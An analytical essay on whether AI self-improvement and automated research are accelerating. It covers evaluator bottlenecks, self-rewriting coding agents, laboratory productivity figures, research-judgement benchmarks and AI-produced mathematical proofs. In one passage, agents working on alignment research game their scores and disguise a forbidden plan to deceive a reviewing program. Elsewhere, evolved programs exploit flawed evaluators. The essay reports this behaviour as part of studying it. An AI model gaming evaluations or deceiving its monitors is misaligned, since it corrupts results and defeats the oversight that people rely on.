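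This limits how much any system that depends on an evaluator can speed up research. If a share *s* of AI research has a usable evaluator, automating that share can make research at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, however often the system improves itself. The limit rises only if AI takes over more kinds of work.

Most of the gain would come once AI could do nearly all the tasks. Going from 90% to 95% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times. Eth and Davidson point out that people would also move to whatever work remained. If AI did 95% of the tasks, the last 5% would get up to 20 times as much human attention as before. Research could therefore speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it, but only if more people can help with the remaining tasks.

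AlphaEvolve's known contribution is very small on this scale. Doubling training efficiency once would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. Cheaper training also doesn't directly add to the number of AI researchers, which depends on the cost of running a trained model. The faster attention kernel would lower that cost.

A better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, but nearly all of Gemini's improvement comes from sources other than AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve can therefore improve with each generation of Gemini while contributing little to the next.

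### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers have tested self-improvement by letting a coding agent rewrite its own scaffold, the program that lets the agent's language model read files, change code and run tests. The model itself stays the same.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edited its own code and could change any part of it. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 17% to 53%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced the same year, applies evolutionary program search to a coding agent's own code. It keeps every version of the agent in an archive. In each round, it picks one version to rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and adds it to the archive. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%.

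A higher score shows that the agent got better at fixing bugs. To find out whether it also got better at improving agents, researchers need to compare it with an improver that doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and it did worse than the full system. This is evidence that some of the gains helped the agent make further gains. It doesn't show that the gains got larger or came faster from round to round.

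An agent can also be good at coding without being good at improving agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the versions with the best scores didn't reliably have the best descendants. They therefore chose which agents to develop further by combining the scores of all of each agent's descendants. This worked better than earlier methods and took less processor time. With GPT-5 as its model, the resulting agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a test it hadn't trained on.

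In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) then improved how agents learn from the archive. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at a time. Theirs can also show it several of its own attempts, or another agent's attempt at the same problem. Using a small open model, they raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with a different model, so it hadn't just adapted to the first model's quirks.

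These gains are large, but people made the change that mattered most here. Liu, Liu and colleagues designed the new ways of comparing attempts, and the system followed them throughout. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) makes the same criticism of self-improving agents that rewrite their own skill files, because the procedure for improving the files stays fixed. It proposes letting that procedure change too, but more slowly.

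Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, went further in July 2026 with AIDE². Its earlier agent, AIDE, works on machine-learning problems by writing programs, testing them and developing the promising ones. Jiang, Weco's chief executive, explains in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites this inner agent. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), after eight days without human help the system had produced a better agent than one experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco calls this the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works.

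The result shows that the outer loop was good at improving research agents. The inner agent also improves programs, and an agent is a program, so there is reason to expect some feedback. But beating the hand-tuned agent doesn't show that the new inner agent would do better in the outer loop. Testing that would require running the old and new agents in the outer loop with the same budget and comparing what they produce. The comparison of eight days with two years also provides little evidence about acceleration, because it measures one improvement against human work and not against the previous improvement.

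A fixed evaluator limits all these systems. An agent that already scores 93% on Polyglot can gain at most seven more points, even if it could still get much better at programming. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reports that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can measure, and proposes a method for getting past that point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that some systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but it found no reliable evidence of acceleration.

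### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. In a March poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the new Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

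Even if researchers really did four times as much work, research as a whole would go only about 1.6 times as fast, using Ho and Whitfill's weights and the same computing power. Eight times as much work would only double the speed. The weights are uncertain, but they show how people can feel several times more productive while their company's progress speeds up much less.

One of Anthropic's tests resembles AlphaEvolve's work on kernels. Each new Claude model receives code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Newer models are clearly much better at this kind of optimisation, but the starting code must have left a lot of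 room for improvement, and Google's experience with Gemini suggests that production code leaves less.

Anthropic argues that gains would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. People would then spend most of their time choosing directions, which is a few per cent of the work, and Claude would do the rest. By the reasoning above, this would speed up research hugely, but only up to a limit. If choosing takes 5% of the work, research could become up to 20 times as fast, but after that, a better Claude would help only by speeding up the choosing. Anthropic thinks Claude may come to do that too, and says that Claude's research judgment is improving.

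OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration*, includes details of how its research team uses coding agents, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Widespread use is good evidence that researchers find the agents helpful, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

Google's figures on code look similar to Anthropic's, even though Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The News International reports that AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says that Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

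*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. He didn't claim that the process ran on its own.

His statement and Google's report can both be true, because steady progress usually requires more and more research. At the chess value of *r*, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much research as the last. If AI supplies much of the extra research, it is a major factor in the progress even though the rate stays the same, because the rate might have fallen without it.

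The faster releases don't contradict this. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't amount to four new generations in five weeks.

Kavukcuoglu's statement would conflict with the October report if he meant that AI had already made Google's overall progress much faster by then. A sudden change after the report probably doesn't explain the difference, since Google must have been developing the later models when it published the report. More likely, he was describing how much AI contributes, while the report was about whether the pace had changed.

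## Does success with a scoring function carry over to open-ended research?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the agents that rewrite their own code all improved something that an evaluator could score. A forecast of fully automated research also has to cover work that has no score, such as choosing a question or deciding whether an answer matters. Success could spread to that work in two ways. People could turn more of research into scored tasks, by writing new evaluators or by using a language model as the evaluator. Models that improve at scored tasks could also improve at the rest of research.

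There is fairly good evidence that people can turn some vague research goals into scored tasks, but the evidence is mixed on whether skill at scored tasks brings good research judgement.

### Reasons to doubt it

In a Scientific American article, Simon Frieder said he expected AlphaEvolve to help only with a "narrow slice" of tasks. In the same article, Mario Krenn described much the same limit more favourably. He thought the approach could work anywhere in science where concrete metrics or simulations show what makes a good solution, and suggested using it to design microscopes, telescopes and materials. Frieder and Krenn could both be right, because many fields have some problems of this kind, but researchers in every field also do a lot of other work.

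In a forum discussion, one reader of the AlphaEvolve white paper argued that a model's ability to make improvements like AlphaEvolve's has almost nothing to do with its ability to innovate elsewhere. The reader's objection was not that the improvements were small, but that AlphaEvolve was improving programs that use computing power to set records, which is hardly conceptual research.

In another forum thread, about whether confident short timelines make sense, a participant expected AI to find plenty of gains on problems that reduce to working through a lot of algebra. They accepted that making new fields amenable to this approach would be weak evidence of progress towards general intelligence, but called it "a very fuzzy signal". They would have been more impressed by a system that came up with new mathematical concepts.

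The "fuzzy signal" view is easier to defend than the view that the gains are almost no evidence. The model that proposes changes to a program can also plan experiments and criticise ideas, so these abilities probably improve together to some extent. We can't tell how much from AlphaEvolve's results, because AlphaEvolve only worked on scored problems.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes which claims different kinds of AI result can support. If a program passes its tests, the researcher can claim that it meets the stated constraints. A broad claim about empirical science, or an explanation of why something works, needs further evidence. Li calls moving from the supported claim to a stronger one "claim drift". Going from "AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres" to "AI can do research" is an example.

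### Which computer-systems problems suit the search?

Research on computer systems should suit evolutionary program search, because researchers often want a faster or cheaper program and can measure whether they have one. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, tried the method on 11 problems in cloud computing, networking, databases and AI, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The method matched or beat the best solution people had found on most of the problems. Each search took 12 hours or less and cost at most $20.

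One problem was to spread a language model's work over many chips. Some models contain many "experts", each of which handles only part of the input, and a chip with too many heavily used experts delays the others. An open-source program took 540 milliseconds to rearrange the experts. A private program from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds because it assigned them in a zigzag, reversing the order of the chips after each round. Suppose two chips share eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Simple alternation gives the chips loads of 20 and 16, while the zigzag gives each a load of 18.

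OpenEvolve started from the slow program, found the zigzag by itself and cut the time to 3.7 milliseconds while keeping the same balance. Cheng and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the base models had seen the private program. Their overview of all 11 results lists only a twofold speed-up over that program, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the zigzag is a real idea and makes AI models cheaper to run.

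Other problems went less well. On compressing a language model, the search produced a method that made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. On one version of a database scheduling problem, it only rediscovered the best published method, which the base models had probably seen in training. Cheng and colleagues give three conditions for the approach to work well:

| Condition | A problem that meets it | A problem that doesn't |
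|---|---|---|
| The change affects a small, separate piece of code | Sharing requests among servers | Keeping many machines in agreement about shared data |
| A test can reliably compare two solutions | Measuring how evenly the servers share the load | Checking that a freely rewritten database query still gives the same answers |
| The test is quick and cheap | Running a small simulator | Training a model on thousands of chips |

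The third condition matters a lot for AI research. Much of it already has a clear score, such as a program's speed or a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. But scoring each candidate can take too much computation for a search, especially if every test means training a large model.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 31 PhD students in computer systems how they spent their research time. The two stages that OpenEvolve automates, designing algorithms and evaluating them, took 21.5% and 20.1% of it. If both became instant, the students' research would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.416)). Only a little over a third of papers at the leading conferences have a performance-improving algorithm as their main contribution. If those papers take as long as others, the two stages account for about 14% of the field's time, and making them instant would speed up the field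 by about 16%.

This was a small survey at one university, and AI tools can now help with other stages, such as building simulators and writing papers. Still, it shows that a tool can beat experts on many of a field's problems and be far from automating the field. Cheng and colleagues expect a "virtuous cycle" in which such systems improve themselves and compound the pace of discovery, but none of their 11 problems tested this.

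A higher score did not always mean a better program. When researchers evolved code to detect failures in a team of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly, much like the programs that exploited flawed evaluators in the 67-problem mathematics study. To evolve code for placing a model's experts on chips, the researchers had to combine balance and speed into a single score. They found it hard to decide how much each should count, and weighted them equally. OpenEvolve then optimised programs for that score, and could not discover whether a different weighting would have been more useful.

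### Turning a vague goal into a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents working on the goal of making an AI model safe, which seems hard to measure. They worked on ten parts of that goal for which other researchers had already built tests, including deception, making things up, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours, with five agents sharing their results.

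Each failure had between three and five tests. For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the agents had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* fractions together and takes the *n*-th root. If a method achieved 80% of the possible improvement on three tests and none on a fourth, an ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. So an agent couldn't get a good score by doing well on one test and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

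The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved the models' scores on a test the agents had never seen, and mostly improved them in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is important evidence for carry-over, because improving the measured score also improved behaviour that the search had not measured. But the improvement didn't carry over when Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single test.

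For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to write down an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

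Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average, whereas expert hints often mattered a great deal on AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The agents may have needed less help because people had already published good approaches to these failures, and the agents read about them before starting. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same earlier technique.

In an early experiment closer to real AI development, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten failures, so it can't show whether Sonnet 5 missed other failures.

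Chen and colleagues point out that unknown or rare failures have no tests, so the agents have nothing to optimise. They propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. These are only proposals for now, but if they worked, AI would take over part of the job of writing evaluators.

The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Some copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the program that reviewed it. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but this depended on monitoring, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

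AI agents can make dangerous errors even when they aren't cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that people find hard to supervise. AI agents could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither people nor other agents would notice. The research would look convincing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, by contrast, a wrong candidate usually fails a check and wastes only computing time.

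### Can a language model be the evaluator?

If nobody can write a formula for good research, a language model might judge it instead. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade programs. If a language model could reliably judge research ideas, the same kind of search could be used on far more research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model sees both proposals and has to choose the one the researchers preferred.

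The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. On 92 pairs, a random guesser would do at least that well about one time in 25, and several models took the test, so the best score could be partly luck. Nearly all the other models were close to chance, including two of the strongest on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, because each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

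The models did somewhat better when the two proposals addressed different research questions, and Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 such pairs. When both proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Researchers also care about whether a technique will work.

The correct answers in TASTE are researchers' opinions. No one carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could sometimes be right. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also questioned whether the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models' low scores show that they can't yet stand in for these researchers, but not necessarily that they judge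 research badly.

A judge's unreliability matters more in a search than in a single choice. Suppose 64 proposals compete in a knockout contest, and the judge picks the better one in any pair 60% of the time. The best proposal has to win six rounds, so its chance of winning the contest is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If the judge is right 77% of the time, that chance rises to about 21%. This assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair. Real contests would include closer pairs than TASTE does, so the judges would probably do worse.

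There is similar evidence from other kinds of research:

- Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference, along with the reviewers' scores for soundness. According to Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, language models that judge such proposals are strongly biased towards approving them.
- *TastyBench* (2025) is an earlier attempt to measure research judgement by asking models which papers would gain citations fastest. The leading models of the time were bad at this, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

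People also find it hard to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. Kanke describes an experiment in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers later carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

If AI makes ideas easier to produce but people still have to judge and test them, untested ideas should pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents how to validate these ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers. It covers science in general, where a test may take months in a laboratory. In AI research, a test often only requires running a program, so testing may be less of a bottleneck.

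### Designing experiments and choosing them

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured all of these except the choice of problem. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them. In each run, the model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The model had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

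Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the comparison. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably used computing time better than the best experts. It also cost about $280 a run, compared with about $9,100 for a person. The multiplier for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, had doubled only about every 15 months and showed no acceleration.

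The tasks have clean scores that take a few minutes to calculate, as AlphaEvolve's often do. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. The models still had the general goal but had to assess their own progress towards it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts could see the score when they worked, so the comparison also understates how well the models would do against people who couldn't.

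In almost all of these runs, the model wrote its own evaluator. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and its evaluators often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain, which seems to be a better approach. But a person had still chosen the goal, and a correct answer existed even though the models couldn't see it.

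Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to classify the originality of 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either. Of these, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a component. People rarely invent a new method in a 40-hour project, so a test of this length can't show whether models only recombine known ideas or whether they are worse at invention than experts.

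The models did show one weakness in judgement. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Skipping this check hardly matters in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, because a valid construction stays valid, but it can lead to false conclusions in machine-learning research.

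Kanke gave the models more freedom. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. The models also predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three language models assessed the results.

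The assessors judged 194 of the experiments, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. Many were obvious next steps, and the assessors judged that 73 both went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, both alone and as teams. Only 5% of the completed experiments opened up a new direction.

The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the assessors' favourite more often than a random choice would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than picking the experiment the model wrote down first. The assessors were also language models, and the *TASTE* results are a reason to be careful with their judgments of value. The counts of experiments that ran successfully are more reliable.

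The two studies together suggest that designing experiments for a given problem and thinking of original ones are separate skills. Opus 5.5 did best on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In Kanke's study, 42 of GPT-6 Astra's 70 experiments went beyond the paper and were not obvious, compared with 10 of Opus 5.5's 65. The assessors recommended a larger follow-up study more often for Opus 5.5's experiments, so the less obvious ideas weren't necessarily more useful. A forecaster who knew only a model's score on assigned problems would have had trouble predicting either result.

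### Could scored tasks alone lead to general research ability?

The reader who dismissed AlphaEvolve's gains also argued that such gains could never lead to an explosive rise in AI capability. The reader granted that AI research also has scores, so AlphaEvolve and its successors might well improve AI. But if language models can make discoveries only where a score exists, the reader argued, no realistic amount of self-improvement will produce a model that makes discoveries without one.

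Success with a scoring function would not carry over to open-ended research if self-improvement only made a model better at tasks it could already do. That is roughly true of an agent that rewrites its scaffold to score higher on a programming test, but less true of research that improves the base model. A language model's loss is a single number, but the text the model has to predict covers law, chemistry, jokes and arguments about which experiments to run. Researchers can lower the loss without knowing how to teach research judgement, and the resulting model may have better judgement anyway. Language models acquired many of their current abilities this way, including the ability to write the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves.

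Jaffe and Sherburn's results support this reply. GPT-4 (2023) had a compute multiplier of about 0.03, while Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, roughly 85 times as high. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training directly for this skill, in which case it improved as a by-product of other progress. AI systems also proved major mathematical theorems in 2026, even though an unfinished proof has no obvious score. This makes it harder to argue that models can discover things only where a graded score exists.

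But the TASTE results suggest that progress elsewhere doesn't always improve research judgement. Two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents were close to chance at choosing between safety proposals. So improvement on scored tasks could be enough in principle, contrary to the objection, but the objection's supporters can reasonably doubt that it will be enough in practice. Much depends on whether the missing skills improve along with the base model or need their own training.

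It may be possible to score some of those skills. Running an experiment shows whether a prediction about it was accurate, so developers can train models on the outcomes. Kanke mentions projects that already do this by carrying out large batches of ideas and training a model on the results. Scoring the choice of question is harder, because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. AlphaEvolve's own results are less useful for training these skills. They would give the next Gemini examples of good programs, but people chose the problems those programs solve.

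Models are improving more slowly at predicting the results of experiments than at designing them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the next score will equal the last one and predicting as accurately as random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

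The assumption about unmeasured skills has a large effect on timelines. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling trend into the AI Futures Model, a published model of how AI might develop. They assumed that skills they hadn't measured, such as choosing problems, would improve as fast as the ones they had. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Results from TASTE and Kanke's study make it doubtful that all these skills improve at the same rate, so this shift is probably too large.

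There is also an economic model of whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress. In this model, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself for most plausible values of the amount by which better researchers speed up research. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

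## Did the later breakthroughs come from the same kind of search?

The major mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general reasoning models that write proofs, and there is no sign that evolutionary program search produced any of them. People who took AlphaEvolve as evidence that AI would soon solve famous problems were right about the outcome, but a different kind of system solved them.

This split had already appeared in 2025. AlphaEvolve found the new Kakeya sets in three dimensions, but Deep Think, a reasoning model, proved that they work for every suitable prime.

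| Result (2026) | What produced it | What people supplied | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems, August | An internal OpenAI model | The problems, and help with writing | Lean, after the model had found the proofs |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | The problem and a very large budget | Lean |
| 372 open problems, October | One OpenAI agent per problem, in most cases | The problems, mostly with a single prompt | Lean, for 42% by 10 October |
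| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | A start-up's research system running an Anthropic model | The problem and the system | Lean, and outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude and a mathematician | The overall direction | Lean, with several checking programs |
| Invariant subspace problem, December | An internal Claude model | Confirmation and better presentation | Anthropic's researchers, and Lean |
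| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, December | A team of Gemini 4 agents | Guidance from a mathematician | Computer check of the main theorems |

### Why a proof is harder to search for than a record

An evaluator gives a larger cap set a higher score, so evolutionary search can build on each small improvement. A proof checker such as Lean, however, accepts only a complete proof, so a proof with one wrong step gets the same result as nonsense.

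Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. About one attempt in a million will be correct throughout. If an evaluator could count the correct steps before the first mistake, a search could keep the best attempt and continue from there. It would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Without such a score, there is no way to tell which failed attempt to build on.

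Now suppose a better model gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes the whole proof in 82% of attempts, with no score to guide it. In real proofs, some steps are much harder than others and a model's mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows how a stronger model can make up for the lack of a graded score.

Lean gives a little more feedback than a yes or no. It can identify the step that fails, and a system can divide a theorem into smaller statements and check each one. But a correct statement may not help prove the theorem, and it's hard to score how much progress it makes toward a proof. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's reach because of this difficulty.

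### From contest problems to open ones

Reasoning models had their first big success in mathematics two months after AlphaEvolve was announced, when an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reported that the system worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists graded its proofs.

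Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without a formal proof checker. The team saw a "humbling gap" between contest problems and mathematical research.

That gap narrowed quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, ten research-level problems that experts had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An evaluator could count the pairs in any one arrangement, but the conjecture is about how the maximum count grows with *n*, so disproving it took a general argument.

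OpenAI reported ten more results in August. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices.

The September result took far more computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and a Lean version of the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

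A group that large presumably had some way to share promising ideas and drop weak ones, so this may be the OpenAI result most similar to evolutionary search. But choosing between unfinished arguments takes judgement, whereas AlphaEvolve mostly chooses between programs by comparing their scores.

### The 372 problems of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems to try. Almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

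*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model received. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

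Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, the type of result most like the objects AlphaEvolve searches for. Most of the others were general proofs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

AlphaEvolve's users have to set up an evaluator for every problem, while OpenAI's system usually needed only a prompt. OpenAI hasn't explained what happened between the prompt and the finished proof, so the system may have compared several drafts. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

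One of the problems, matrix multiplication, allows a direct comparison with AlphaEvolve. When AlphaEvolve's 48-step method is applied to large *n*×*n* matrices, the number of steps grows as *n* to the power of about 2.792. People had already lowered that exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, and seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in a November post (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

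For large matrices, doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, by about 6.93 with AlphaEvolve's, and by about 4.76 at the new exponent. The exponent doesn't determine how many multiplications it takes to multiply two 4×4 matrices, so the question AlphaEvolve worked on is still worth asking. But AlphaEvolve could not have found the November result by searching for better methods, because each method it finds proves only that a certain number of multiplications is enough. Proving that a smaller number is never enough requires an argument that covers every possible method.

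### Three proofs from Anthropic's models

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data after reading exponentially less of it than ordinary computers need to. The answer depends on polynomials whose inputs are bits (zeros and ones) and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs.

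PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2 when *x*₂ is 1 and has no effect when *x*₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of *x*₂ is also 0.02.

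The conjecture is that if the polynomial's value varies enough, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could then predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without reading many more bits than the quantum computer does. Evolutionary search could have looked for a polynomial that violates the conjecture, but it could not have shown that none exists.

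Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August are writing a shorter explanation. They told PSI that the proof extends several lines of earlier work and brings them together "in a rather magical way".

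A person played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been interested in the problem since he was a student. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

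Experts' hints helped AlphaEvolve in a similar way, but Claude's suggestion contributed to the reasoning itself, while AlphaEvolve mostly worked out the details of an approach people had set up. Alpöge's account covers only one collaboration, so it can't show how far Claude would have got with a less knowledgeable partner.

The invariant subspace problem shows why finding even a counterexample can require more than a scoring function. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must keep every point of some smaller flat slice inside that slice.

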